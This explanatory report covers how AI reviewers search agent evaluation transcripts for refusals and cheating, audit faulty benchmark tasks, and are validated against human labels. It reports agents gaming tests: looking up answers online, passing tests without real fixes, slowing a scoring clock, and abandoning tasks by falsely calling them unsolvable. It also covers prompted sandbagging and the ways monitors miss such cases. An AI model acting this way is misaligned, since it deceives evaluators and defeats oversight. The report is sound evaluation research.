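F1 = 2 × right flags / (2 × right flags + wrong flags + missed cases)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. If 1% of transcripts contain a refusal and a reviewer flags every transcript, its recall is 100% and its precision is 1%. The ordinary average would be about 50%, but F1 is only about 2%. When GPT-5 looked for defective airline tasks, it flagged 23 correctly, flagged 12 wrongly and missed two, which gave it an F1 of 77%.

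Dubois and colleagues report a nearly perfect score of 0.998, but it is unclear which model they tested. They introduce the test as a validation of GPT-5, then attribute the scores to Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic. This matters because they advise retesting the whole reviewer whenever the model changes. The transcript counts are also inconsistent. They report 400 attempts at 40 Cybench tasks, a database of 1,247 transcripts covering 15 tasks, and a validation set of 400, although a quarter of 1,247 is about 312.

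If the set did contain 400 transcripts, an F1 that rounds to 0.998 is possible only if the reviewer made exactly one mistake and correctly flagged at least 200 refusals. At least half of the set must then have been refusals, which left the reviewer few chances to raise false alarms. Suppose the set contained 250 refusals and 150 other transcripts, and the one mistake was flagging a transcript that wasn't a refusal. With the same error rates on 10,000 transcripts, 1% of them refusals, the reviewer would flag all 100 refusals and 66 other transcripts, and its F1 would fall to 0.75.

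Choosing among the four categories was harder, and the reviewer chose correctly for 396 of the 400 transcripts (99.0%). One of the four mistakes was presumably the one about whether the agent had refused, and the other three confused one kind of refusal with another.

Dubois and colleagues noticed in the results that some models abandoned the task to avoid using tokens on it, claiming that it was unsolvable or that the environment was faulty. They widened the definition of indirect refusal to include an agent that abandons a task by "claiming an unsolvable challenge". They then reran the reviewer on the validation set and judged that it was better at distinguishing the kinds of non-compliance. They give no new score, so the 0.998 applies only to the old definition. A new score from the same set would also have been too favourable, because they had used that set to find the problem.

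The wider definition of refusal suits Cybench, where human competitors have solved the tasks. It would be a mistake on a benchmark such as ExploitGym, where agents probably can't break many of the targets in the specified way. An agent that stops and reports that it can't break the target may be right, but the reviewer would still count this as a refusal. A rubric that works on one benchmark can therefore fail on another, even when the same model applies it.

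Once the reviewer has sorted the transcripts, the evaluator can compare refusals across models and tasks. Dubois and colleagues suggest rerunning the models on the tasks they refused, which would help show how much of the low score came from refusals.

### How CAISI searched for cheating

Refusals were common enough in the Cybench transcripts for people to notice them while reading a few. CAISI was looking for cheating, which was much rarer, in transcripts it had already collected for other purposes. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, it wrote a separate rubric for each benchmark. The rubric listed the known ways of cheating on that benchmark, with examples of what to include and exclude, and had a category for any other cheating. The reviewer received the rubric, the transcript, the original score and the intended solution, and could mark cases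 where cheating had led directly to a pass.

Three AI models read each transcript separately. For every kind of cheating that a model detected, it gave a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI then averaged the confidence scores and included detections with an average of at least 5 in its published results. People checked every case in which cheating had led to a pass.

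CAISI's first rubrics were broader, and its early reviewers were deliberately "overzealous". Some flagged every internet search, and others flagged every successful solution that differed from the intended one. Most of the agents' internet use was innocent, such as installing software or reading documentation, so flagging every search was bound to produce many false flags. CAISI preferred these to missed cases. A person who reads a false flag can add an exclusion to the rubric, but nobody sees a missed case, so the rubric doesn't get corrected. Broad rubrics also help when nobody yet knows how agents cheat on a benchmark, because a person can recognise a new method among the flags even if the rubric doesn't describe it.

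When the three models disagreed about a transcript, CAISI also looked for an unclear rule in the rubric and rewrote it. In the final system, averaging the models' confidence scores reduces the effect of one model's occasional mistake, but not of mistakes that all three make. Averaging can also hide a correct detection. If a model that reports nothing counts as zero, a case that one model flags with a confidence of 10 and the other two miss averages 3.3, which is below the threshold. If two models flag it with a confidence of 8, the average is 5.3, which meets the threshold.

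The confirmed cases were few:

| Benchmark | How the agent passed | Share of transcripts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found the answer online | 0.3% | GPT-5 (three cases), o3 (one) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up a newer version of the code | 0.1% | o3 (two) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Satisfied the tests without properly fixing the fault | 0.2% | o4-mini (five) |
| CVE-Bench, internal version | Caused the required effect without using the specified vulnerability | 4.8% | Several, including Opus 4, o1 and GPT-4o |

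These shares pool all the models that CAISI ran on a benchmark, so they hide differences between models. On SWE-bench, o4-mini, one of the five models tested, produced all five cases of passing the tests without a proper fix, a rate of 1% for that model. On Cybench, only GPT-5 and o3 passed by finding answers online, and they were among the newer and more capable models. The pooled rate of 0.3% would therefore be a poor guide to what a newer model might do.

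Hamin and Edelman label the rates as lower bounds. The human check removes wrong flags but can't add cases that the AI reviewers missed, and CAISI acknowledges that they may have missed some. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI also counted a solution as gaming the tests only if it would clearly fail as a fix in the real software, which left out doubtful cases. The gap between the true and published rates depends on the share of cases the reviewers found, which CAISI doesn't report. If they found half, the true rate on Cybench would be 0.6%, double the published rate.

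Dubois and colleagues recommend also reading transcripts that the reviewer did not flag, to check for missed cases. For behaviour this rare, the check requires a lot of reading. Four cases at a rate of 0.3% imply roughly 1,300 Cybench transcripts. To show with 95% confidence that the review had missed no more than another 0.3%, people would have to read most of them and find nothing. They could reduce the work by reading only the attempts that passed. They could also use a broader reviewer to select transcripts, such as all those with any internet use, but that would leave out cheating that didn't involve the internet.

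The rates also can't show which benchmark is easiest to cheat on, because CAISI ran different models on different benchmarks, with different numbers of attempts.

### Fixed questions and open-ended searches

CAISI wrote its own software on top of Inspect, the framework it uses to run evaluations. Evaluators can also start with a ready-made tool such as Inspect Scout or Docent, which suit different stages of a review.

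Evaluators use Scout to ask a prepared question about every transcript. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* mentions reviewers that look for refusals, signs that a model knows it is in a test, and attempts to use unavailable tools. The answers go into a table beside the model's name, the task and the original score, so the evaluator can count refusals by model or check whether they correlate with failure. Scout can also compare the answers with human labels during the same run. It can handle thousands of transcripts, and Meridian Labs' *Workflow* notes that model developers typically charge half price for work that can wait up to a day.

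The table may still have gaps, because a reviewer model can refuse to analyse a transcript, just as an agent can refuse a task. Scout records the refusal as an error, and the evaluator can then try again or declare the review complete without the missing answers. In a cyber evaluation, leaving out these answers could bias the result, because a reviewer may be most likely to refuse the transcripts with the most harmful content.

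Docent is more useful when the evaluator doesn't yet know what to ask. Transluce's *Welcome to Docent* describes it as a tool for summarising, searching and grouping transcripts. In the original version, the user described a behaviour, and the software searched for it and sorted the matches into groups. Transluce now recommends that the user ask a coding agent a question in ordinary language. The agent answers it by writing a program that selects transcripts from a database, has a model read each one, and has a model group the results. The user can approve each reading step before it runs.

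Transluce's *Analysis Plans* gives an example in which the user wants to know what mistakes agents make. The program selects 100 transcripts, and a small model summarises the mistakes in each in a sentence or two. A larger model then reads all 100 summaries at once and sorts them into five to ten categories. The analysis takes 101 model calls, and nobody has to choose the categories beforehand. But the larger model never reads the transcripts, so its categories can't include a mistake that the small model left out of its summary. It will also probably produce at least five categories, because the prompt specifies five to ten, even if the agents made only two kinds of mistake.

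Transluce also warns that a model asked to compare two transcripts is likely to describe a difference even when there is no real one. It recommends using comparisons to suggest hypotheses, then testing them by measuring each transcript separately. For example, to find out whether one agent spends less time exploring files than another, the evaluator should have a model estimate the time in each transcript and then compare the estimates.

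The tools overlap, since Docent can also apply a fixed rubric to every transcript, which is how Kapoor and colleagues used it. Open-ended search is best used early in a review, to learn what the transcripts contain, before the evaluator uses a fixed question to get a count. The size of a group in a first search is a poor estimate of how common a behaviour is, because the model chose the groups after reading the transcripts and nobody has tested its grouping against human labels.

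By default, both tools also leave out information that a reviewer looking for cheating would need. Scout removes the system message, which may contain the rules the agent was supposed to follow. Docent hides the information stored alongside a transcript, which often includes the score. Evaluators can change either setting, but if they keep Scout's default, they may ask a model whether an agent broke the rules without giving the model those rules.

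## How AI helps to find faulty tasks and wrong answers

An AI reviewer that has the rules, the score and the intended solution can check both the agent and the benchmark. A task is faulty if its instructions are ambiguous, its answer key is wrong, its environment is inconsistent, or its tests accept bad solutions or reject good ones. Such a fault can distort the result of every model that attempts the task.

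People used to find these faults by hand. For MMLU-Redux, researchers rechecked thousands of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench in 2024, with three engineers on each problem. OpenAI kept 500 of the problems as SWE-bench Verified. The review took about 5,100 readings, and serious faults remained.

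### Signs in the results

Scores can show which tasks to check. A task that nearly every model fails may be impossible or just hard, so on a very difficult benchmark such a failure is only weak evidence of a fault. A task that strong models fail more often than weak ones is more suspicious. A strong model may follow a written rule that the answer key contradicts, while a weaker model overlooks the rule and happens to match the key.

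If several models give the same answer and it differs from the answer key, the key may be wrong. On questions with an open numerical answer, two models making unrelated mistakes will rarely arrive at the same wrong number. On a multiple-choice question with four options, they would pick the same wrong option about a third of the time, so agreement is weaker evidence there.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found two faulty problems while testing GPT-5.2 Pro on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, its benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro and one setting of GPT-5.2 should have received credit for both problems, and GPT-5 Pro and two other settings of GPT-5.2 for one.

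Models can also make the same mistake, so evaluators use these signs only to choose which tasks to check. An AI reviewer then reads the task, the answer key and some of the attempts, and a person decides whether the task or answer key is faulty.

An AI reviewer needs an explicit instruction to look for faults, because a model trying to solve a task often doesn't notice them. The mathematics benchmark SOOHAK includes 99 problems with contradictions or missing assumptions, and a model earns credit on them only by naming the flaw. According to The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems that have no solution*, every tested model did this on fewer than half of them. The best, GLM-5, came close to half, while the Qwen3 models stayed below 3%. These figures are not error rates for AI reviewers, because a reviewer with an answer key and failed attempts to compare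 has an easier job, and newer models may do better.

### Half of the airline tasks

Kirgis and colleagues used this approach on τ-Bench Airline, where an agent must follow a policy document as it looks up and changes customers' bookings in a database. They had results for 13 agents on its 50 tasks. They began with tasks where the agents' combined success rate was below 5% and where the more capable agents did relatively worse. They used these patterns to write and refine a rubric, which GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then applied in Docent.

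Under the rubric, the reviewer first rules out an error by the agent. It stops if the agent clearly broke the written policy or ignored one of the customer's main requirements. Otherwise, it looks for a fault in the task:

- The answer key conflicts with the policy.
- The answer key depends on data that differ from what the agent's tools returned.
- The customer's request has several reasonable readings, and the key accepts only one.

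The reviewer labels the task faulty only if one of these best explains the failure, and it has to cite evidence from the transcript. This order protects against excusing a bad agent, but it can hide a faulty task. If an agent breaks the policy on a task whose answer key is also wrong, the reviewer stops before checking the key.

Kirgis and colleagues give two accounts of what the reviewers received. In the main text, the reviewers saw the prompt, the transcript, the agent's submission and the correct answer, but not whether the attempt had passed, and had to judge whether it should have. In the appendix, they saw failed attempts, and the rubric's first step was to stop if an attempt was not marked as a failure. Only the procedure in the main text could also let reviewers notice attempts that passed undeservedly.

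People then checked the 50 tasks and found faults in 25. In nine, the answer key required something the policy forbade, such as cancelling a booking that didn't qualify. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading. For example, the tool for upgrading a cabin changed only the price.

The manual check was necessary even with two AI reviewers. Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33 tasks, including 24 of the 25 faulty ones. GPT-5 flagged 29 of the same tasks, but only 23 of its flags were correct, so at least six of the tasks both models flagged were not faulty. Human reviewers also disagreed. The Amazon team flagged 20 of the 25 faulty tasks and four others. Even if only the 20 tasks that both teams flagged are faulty, they make up 40% of the benchmark.

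### What excluding them shows

Kirgis and colleagues report scores as pass∧5, which is pass^k (the chance that all k attempts succeed) with k = 5, averaged over the tasks. If an agent makes nᵢ attempts at task i and cᵢ of them succeed, the estimate for T tasks is

pass∧5 = (1/T) × Σ C(cᵢ, 5) / C(nᵢ, 5)

Here C(a, 5) is the number of ways to choose five things from a set of size a. Each fraction is the share of possible groups of five attempts in which every attempt succeeded. With five attempts, a task scores 1 if all five succeeded and 0 otherwise. With ten attempts and nine successes, it scores 126/252, or 50%.

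When Kirgis and colleagues excluded the 25 faulty tasks, the average pass∧5 across the 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Nearly all of that rise comes from dividing by fewer tasks. On average, the agents passed 10.4 of the original 50 tasks and 10 of the 25 that remained. They had therefore passed only 0.4 of the 25 excluded tasks, an average pass∧5 of 1.6%.

This shows that half of the benchmark could hardly register a success, so the original score was poor evidence that the agents were weak. It doesn't show that the agents' true score is 40%, because the average for the full set would be 20% if they failed all 25 faulty tasks after repair, and 70% if they passed all of them every time. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the benchmark had understated the agents' capability by about half, but this follows only if the repaired tasks would be about as hard as the others.

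Removing any 25 tasks that agents almost never pass would also double the score, whether or not the tasks were faulty. Excluding these 25 is justified because each has a documented fault, such as mismatched names in a booking, that a sceptic can check without knowing which agents failed.

Even a score on sound tasks can leave out important differences between agents. In 13 of the 25 remaining tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal pass∧5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

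### Two audits of coding benchmarks

To choose which problems to examine in its later audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI ran its model o3 on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers then reviewed each of these problems independently, and another team checked every fault they reported.

The reviewers found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the 138 problems, or about 82. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a specific implementation detail. For example, one set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. One of these problems came from a code change that fixed three issues, only one of which appeared in the description. The remaining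 faulty problems, 5.1% of the 138, had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the 138 problems were not a random sample. OpenAI chose problems that o3 had trouble with, and these are likely to include problems that reject correct solutions. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the 500, and the true share is higher if any of the other 362 are faulty.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered nearly impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model recalled in its chain of thought roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

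OpenAI then used AI to look for other signs that models had seen the problems in training. GPT-5 received each problem with its solution and spent 15 turns trying to get three other models to reveal what they remembered. A judge model rated how much they revealed, and in the strongest cases another judge checked that GPT-5 had not supplied the answer. People reviewed the strong examples that OpenAI published. Every model tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems.

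OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with longer and more realistic coding tasks, but has since withdrawn that recommendation. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then had these tasks reviewed in two ways.

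In one review, AI agents investigated each flagged task. They could read the code and run the tests, which helped them tell whether nearby code resolved an apparent ambiguity. OpenAI repeated each investigation several times, and a researcher read the summaries and made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other review, five software engineers examined each task and formed their own opinions before consulting the AI analysis. They found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

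The researcher confirmed 70% of the filter's flags and the engineers confirmed 87%. But the deeper reviews covered only the 286 flagged tasks, not the other 445, so the audit gives no estimate of how many broken tasks the filter missed. OpenAI could have estimated this by having engineers review a random sample of the unflagged tasks. If they had read 100 and found none broken, the upper limit on the share of broken tasks among the 445 would have been about 3% by the rule of three, or 13 tasks.

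One person's audit of the whole set provides a rough check on the unflagged tasks. In *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a contributor to the forum LessWrong reports that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable because of ambiguities or tests that are too narrow. Excluding tasks whose main fault is that the tests are too lenient, OpenAI's totals fall to about 23% and 25%, close to the contributor's upper figure. A single audit is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that the filter missed many unsolvable tasks.

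### Errors in FrontierMath

Math problems don't require guessing what maintainers prefer, but checking an answer can take a long time. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. When Epoch AI released the benchmark, it estimated that 7% of the problems had errors, but the true share was about six times as high (Epoch AI, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*).

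In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid but held back new scores until people had reviewed the problems thoroughly. A month later, it released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, out of the original 350.

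The May review flagged about 117 of the 350 problems, and the final count of faulty problems was 147, so at least about 30 were found later, even if every flag was right. Epoch doesn't say in the changelog whether people or models found them, which model it used for the review, or how it checked problems without flags. But the review covered the whole benchmark, so the 42%, unlike OpenAI's 59.4%, is a share of the full set.

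Epoch corrected most of the faulty problems instead of dropping them, so it did not have to guess how models would have done on them. If only the answer key was wrong, an evaluator can regrade the old answers, but if the question changed, the evaluator has to run the models on it again.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores rose on the corrected version and the ranking of models stayed similar. The errors had mattered a good deal for the strongest models. In the hardest tier, 19 of 50 problems had errors. If each error caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a model that solved every problem in that tier would have scored 62% on the old version. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected version.

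The headline percentages from the four audits have different denominators, so they are easier to compare as shares of the full benchmark:

| Benchmark | Tasks in the full set | How tasks came up for close review | Tasks judged faulty | Share of the full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench Airline | 50 | People checked all of them | 25 | 50% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | o3 did not solve 138 consistently | about 82 | at least 16% |
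| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | An automated filter flagged 286 | 200 or 249 | 27% or 34% |
| FrontierMath | 350 | AI-assisted review of the whole set | 147 | 42% |

### Faults that produce passes

An evaluator who examines only failures can find tests that reject correct solutions, but will miss tests that accept wrong ones, because those solutions pass.

Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks, but weak tests accepted wrong solutions in ten of the passes, and overly strict tests rejected correct solutions in ten of the failures. The model really solved 60 tasks, so its score happens to be accurate. If an evaluator reviews only the failures and correctly regrades those ten, the score rises to 70%, even though the model solved only 60 tasks.

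Developers have an incentive to investigate failures more than passes, since investigating failures can raise their model's score and investigating passes can only lower it. OpenAI audited two coding benchmarks that are used to compare its own models with competitors' models. Its engineers' evidence can still be sound, but the choice of what to examine affects the result even when every verdict is fair.

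The audit of SWE-bench Verified had this limitation. It began with problems that o3 often failed, and both of its main categories of fault consist of tests that demand too much. Searching among failures also becomes less effective as models memorise solutions, because a model may then pass a faulty problem, and the search would miss it. If OpenAI had started from GPT-5.2's failures, it could have overlooked the 31 nearly impossible problems that GPT-5.2 solved.

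In the SWE-bench Pro audit, OpenAI looked for tests that accept incomplete fixes, a fault that inflates scores. The engineers chose this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks (about 69), but the review led by AI agents did so in only 4.1% (about 30). The two reviews differed more on this fault than on any other.

A model can also pass good tests without solving the task itself. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

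Some faults produce both false failures and false passes. In the nine airline tasks where the answer key contradicted the policy, an agent that obeyed the policy would fail, while one that broke it could pass. Reviewing failures reveals these tasks, and excluding them also removes the false passes. But reviewing failures won't reveal a fault that lets every agent pass.

The obvious remedy is to review a random sample of passes as well as the failures. The rubric has to let reviewers assess passes, too. A reviewer following the published airline rubric would stop at the first step if the attempt had succeeded, however badly the agent had behaved.

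### Inspecting the scoring code

Evaluators can also have an AI agent examine the grader before any model takes the test. This avoids the problem of choosing tasks by their results, because there are no results yet.

An AI agent compares each task description with the code that scores it. A task described as a test of one skill may be scored only on something easier to produce. The agent also checks whether the model being tested could reach the answer key or change the scoring program. Ordinary software analysis can help by tracing which parts of a system can read or change which data, without relying on a language model's judgement.

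When the agent suspects a weakness, it can write a submission that does none of the intended work and run it through the real grader in an isolated copy of the benchmark. If the submission passes, the weakness is real. A person can repeat this test, which makes it a firmer basis for a decision than a model's opinion of a transcript. The agent can also submit a solution known to be correct. If that solution fails, the grader is too strict or the environment is broken.

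When an AI agent finds no weaknesses in a benchmark, that is weaker evidence than when it finds one, because it may have missed something. Developers can test the agent on weaknesses that people have already found, but if they keep adjusting it until it finds them all, its success rate on those weaknesses is a poor guide to how well it will do on a new benchmark.

A confirmed weakness shows that a model could get an undeserved pass, but not that any model has done so. To find out whether the weakness affected a published score, evaluators have to search the transcripts of the attempts that passed.

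## How AI reviewers are tested against human judgement

An AI reviewer that searches those attempts will miss some cheating and raise some false alarms. Evaluators measure these mistakes using a validation set, a group of transcripts that people have labelled. What evaluators can learn from it depends on which transcripts they chose and how people labelled them.

### Building a validation set

Dubois and colleagues recommend running the AI reviewer first and then sampling from its results. The sample should include passed and failed attempts, every category in the rubric, cases where the reviewer's judgement was uncertain, and transcripts it did not flag. If a category is very rare, evaluators may have to collect more transcripts or use artificial ones.

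People should label the transcripts without seeing the AI reviewer's answers, and ideally without knowing what result the evaluator expects. Researchers who label transcripts to test their own reviewer should at least put them in random order, because the order can affect their ratings.

Kirgis and colleagues recommend testing an AI reviewer on transcripts that were not used to refine its rubric. If an evaluator rewrites a rule until the reviewer classifies 50 transcripts correctly, its success on those 50 is weak evidence that it will classify other transcripts correctly.

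In a validation set, the transcripts without cheating need as much care as those with it. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, argues that honest failures are the hardest to classify. In this small study, an agent had to match orders with delivery records, and its visible score was the share of listed orders it had marked complete. It could cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list, but an agent that recorded the wrong quantities by mistake could end up with the same undeserved score. With one prompt, a small Llama model flagged 13 of 14 transcripts with attempted cheating, but also 20 of 35 honest failures. If the only transcripts without cheating in a validation set are clean successes, evaluators won't discover how often their reviewer makes this mistake.

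When several people label each transcript, evaluators can measure how well they agree. The plain percentage of agreement is misleading when the behaviour is rare. Suppose two people read 100 transcripts and each labels five as cheating, but they pick entirely different ones. They agree on 90 transcripts without agreeing on a single case. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

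kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so kappa is about −0.05, slightly worse than chance. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.82 among three software engineers who independently reviewed AI-generated examples for TRACE, a set of 517 coding transcripts. They rejected about a fifth of the examples, more often in the more subjective categories.

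Evaluators may also want people to read the hardest cases, since these expose unclear rules, but such a sample gives a poor estimate of overall accuracy. *BAITBENCH* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to look for cheating on machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts. People then labelled 31 transcripts, selected with a focus on difficult ones, without seeing the models' answers. Among the 25 with clear verdicts, each model matched the human label on 19, or 76%. Either model's accuracy on ordinary transcripts could be much higher.

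### Why checking the flags is not enough

Suppose 30 of 10,000 transcripts show cheating, and an AI reviewer catches 90% of them (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of the rest (its false positive rate). It flags 27 real cases and about 100 transcripts without cheating. People who read everything it flagged can calculate that about 21% of the flags are correct (its precision). They can't calculate its recall, because they never see the three cases it missed. If the set had contained 270 cases and the reviewer had caught only 10% of them, they would still have found 27 real cases among about 127 flags.

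Reading some unflagged transcripts helps tell these situations apart. If the reviewer had missed 243 cases, a random sample of 120 unflagged transcripts would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Confirming that a reviewer is good takes much more reading. If people read 1,000 unflagged transcripts and find no cheating, there could still be about 30 missed cases in the rest of the set, by the rule of three. The reviewer's recall could be as low as 47%, even though in this example it is 90%.

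To test a reviewer on rare behaviour, evaluators need a fairly large supply of known cases, which they can gather from many evaluations or produce on purpose. A reviewer that catches 27 of 30 known cases has a measured recall of 90%, but its true recall could be from about 74% to 97%.

A set with many known cases has a much higher prevalence than a real evaluation, so the precision measured on it will be too high. Evaluators can instead take the recall and false positive rate from the validation set and calculate the precision to expect at a realistic prevalence:

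precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

With a recall of 90%, this gives:

| Prevalence | Precision at a 1% false positive rate | Precision at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 21% | 5% |
| 1% | 48% | 15% |
| 10% | 91% | 67% |
| 50% | 99% | 95% |

The last row shows that both reviewers would look excellent on a validation set where half the transcripts contain cheating. When only 0.3% do, which is the rate of successful cheating that CAISI published for Cybench, about four in five of one reviewer's flags are wrong, and about 19 in 20 of the other's.

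This calculation requires an accurate false positive rate, and measuring one requires many innocent transcripts. If a reviewer raises no false flags on 100 of them, its false positive rate could still be 3%. On the 10,000 transcripts in the example, that rate would produce about 300 false flags and a precision of 8%.

Low precision is acceptable if people read every flagged transcript, since reading 127 is far less work than reading 10,000. But it is a serious problem if flags change the score automatically, unless the evaluator corrects the overall score for the AI reviewer's known error rates.

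### METR's MALT dataset

METR had been using AI reviewers in its evaluations without reliable labels to test them on, so it built MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a dataset of 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. METR has published 7,179 of the transcripts and withheld those from non-public tasks, partly to keep the answers out of training data.

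| Group | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| Unprompted: trying to bypass or ignore the task's constraints | 103 |
| Unprompted: giving up with ample resources left | 32 |
| Unprompted: reasoning about elements of the task | 15 |
| Unprompted: other behaviour, such as hardcoding a solution or noticing the test | 34 |
| Prompted: behaviour resembling sandbagging, such as sabotage or selective refusal | 1,505 |
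| Innocent, confirmed by a person | 1,014 |
| Presumed innocent, not individually reviewed | 8,229 |

A transcript can have several labels, so the groups add up to slightly more than the total. METR calls the behaviour in the first group generalised reward hacking. Unlike CAISI's published cheating rates, this label covers failed attempts as well as successful ones.

METR found the natural cases of reward hacking by looking for unusual scores, searching for words such as "exploit" and "hack", and having models classify some transcripts. A person reviewed each case before METR included it. METR also looked for natural sandbagging but found none, apart from some agents that gave up early.

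METR produced examples by instructing models to sandbag (deliberately underperform) or sabotage their work without getting caught. All the sandbagging examples come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which followed these instructions more consistently than the DeepSeek and Qwen models METR tried. In its chain of thought, the model often mentioned that it was following instructions, which would have made the test too easy. METR had Claude Sonnet 4 remove these mentions, for example by changing "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task". METR put every chain of thought through the same process, including those from ordinary attempts, so that signs of editing wouldn't identify the prompted ones. It checked 100 transcripts and found no incorrect edits.

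METR estimates that 6% of the presumed innocent transcripts, or about 490, are mislabelled. Even a perfect reviewer could therefore appear to have a false positive rate of up to 6%, which makes these transcripts unsuitable for measuring a low rate. METR tested its reviewers only on the 2,690 transcripts that people had checked.

### How well the reviewers did on MALT

METR split each transcript into parts and repeated the first five messages in every part, so the AI reviewer always knew the task. The reviewer gave a score from 0 to 10 and a reason. METR tested for two kinds of misbehaviour, reward hacking and sandbagging, but did not publish separate results for them. The reviewer only had to tell each kind from transcripts without misbehaviour, which is easier than also telling different kinds of misbehaviour apart.

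One measure of performance is the AUROC, the chance that an AI reviewer gives a higher score to a randomly chosen transcript that contains the misbehaviour than to a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. METR's best reviewers reached 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. At a false positive rate of 5%, they caught 87% of the reward hacking transcripts and 78% of the sandbagging ones.

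METR chose a 5% false-positive rate because it thought its staff could handle that many false alarms during an evaluation. If 30 of 10,000 transcripts (0.3%) were real cases, a reviewer with the reward-hacking figures would correctly flag about 26 of them and wrongly flag about 500 others.

GPT-5 was the best reviewer overall. The Claude models did rather poorly, but METR suspects this was because it used the same prompt for every model and did little to improve it. The reward-hacking results are also imprecise. If all 103 natural cases were in the test, a measured recall of 87% is compatible with a true recall between about 79% and 92%.

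Some misses were surprising. In one task, an agent had to speed up a piece of code. It replaced the scoring program's clock with one that ran at a thousandth of the normal speed, and left a comment in the code describing the trick. The reviewer, o4-mini, scored this transcript 0 and wrote that the agent had made valid improvements without tampering with timers.

METR also tested the reviewer without the agent's chain of thought. This made little difference for reward hacking, which usually leaves evidence in the code, though METR had only a few cases with visible reasoning to compare. The reviewer got worse at detecting sandbagging; in some of those transcripts, only the reasoning showed the behaviour, and the agent's actions looked like ordinary incompetence. Making the chain of thought vaguer or shorter, or putting part of it in a foreign language, had little effect on the results.

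The sandbagging result probably overstates how well reviewers would do in practice. The agent had been told to sandbag and often stated its plan openly in its reasoning, and METR edited mentions of those instructions into statements of intent. A model that sandbagged on its own initiative might not state its intent at all. METR says that many prompted examples are obvious, and that real sandbagging could look just like the work of a weaker model. The examples also reflect the habits of a single model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

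The natural examples have a different weakness because they include only cases that someone found, often with a keyword search or another model. The cases those searches missed may also be harder for an AI reviewer to catch. When METR evaluated GPT-5, its reviewers missed a few obvious cases of reward hacking that METR found by other methods. METR concludes that good performance on MALT is neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real risks.

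### Later tests with agents and long transcripts

Results from simpler material also overstate how well reviewers handle agents. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined eleven public datasets and tested six relatively cheap models on 5,021 examples from six of those datasets. The best model had an AUROC of 0.962 on the pooled examples. But on MALT and TRACE, where agents use tools over many steps, the four strongest models with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the other datasets, and their recall was 24.7 to 28.4 points lower.

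These datasets differ in several ways, including their tasks, transcript lengths and labelling methods, so Quan and colleagues can't say which difference caused the drop. About 420 of the examples came from MALT. They also excluded transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens, which would rule out many transcripts from real evaluations.

The same tests complicate METR's finding about the chain of thought. Removing the agent's reasoning lowered one Qwen reviewer's AUROC from 0.977 to 0.950 but raised a smaller one's from 0.779 to 0.849, apparently because more evidence can confuse a weak reviewer.

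Kezendirane cites evidence that leading models miss subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often when 800,000 tokens of harmless activity come first. A reviewer that scores well on short transcripts could therefore miss most such actions in long ones. Splitting transcripts, as METR did, should reduce this problem, but it makes connections between distant events harder to notice.

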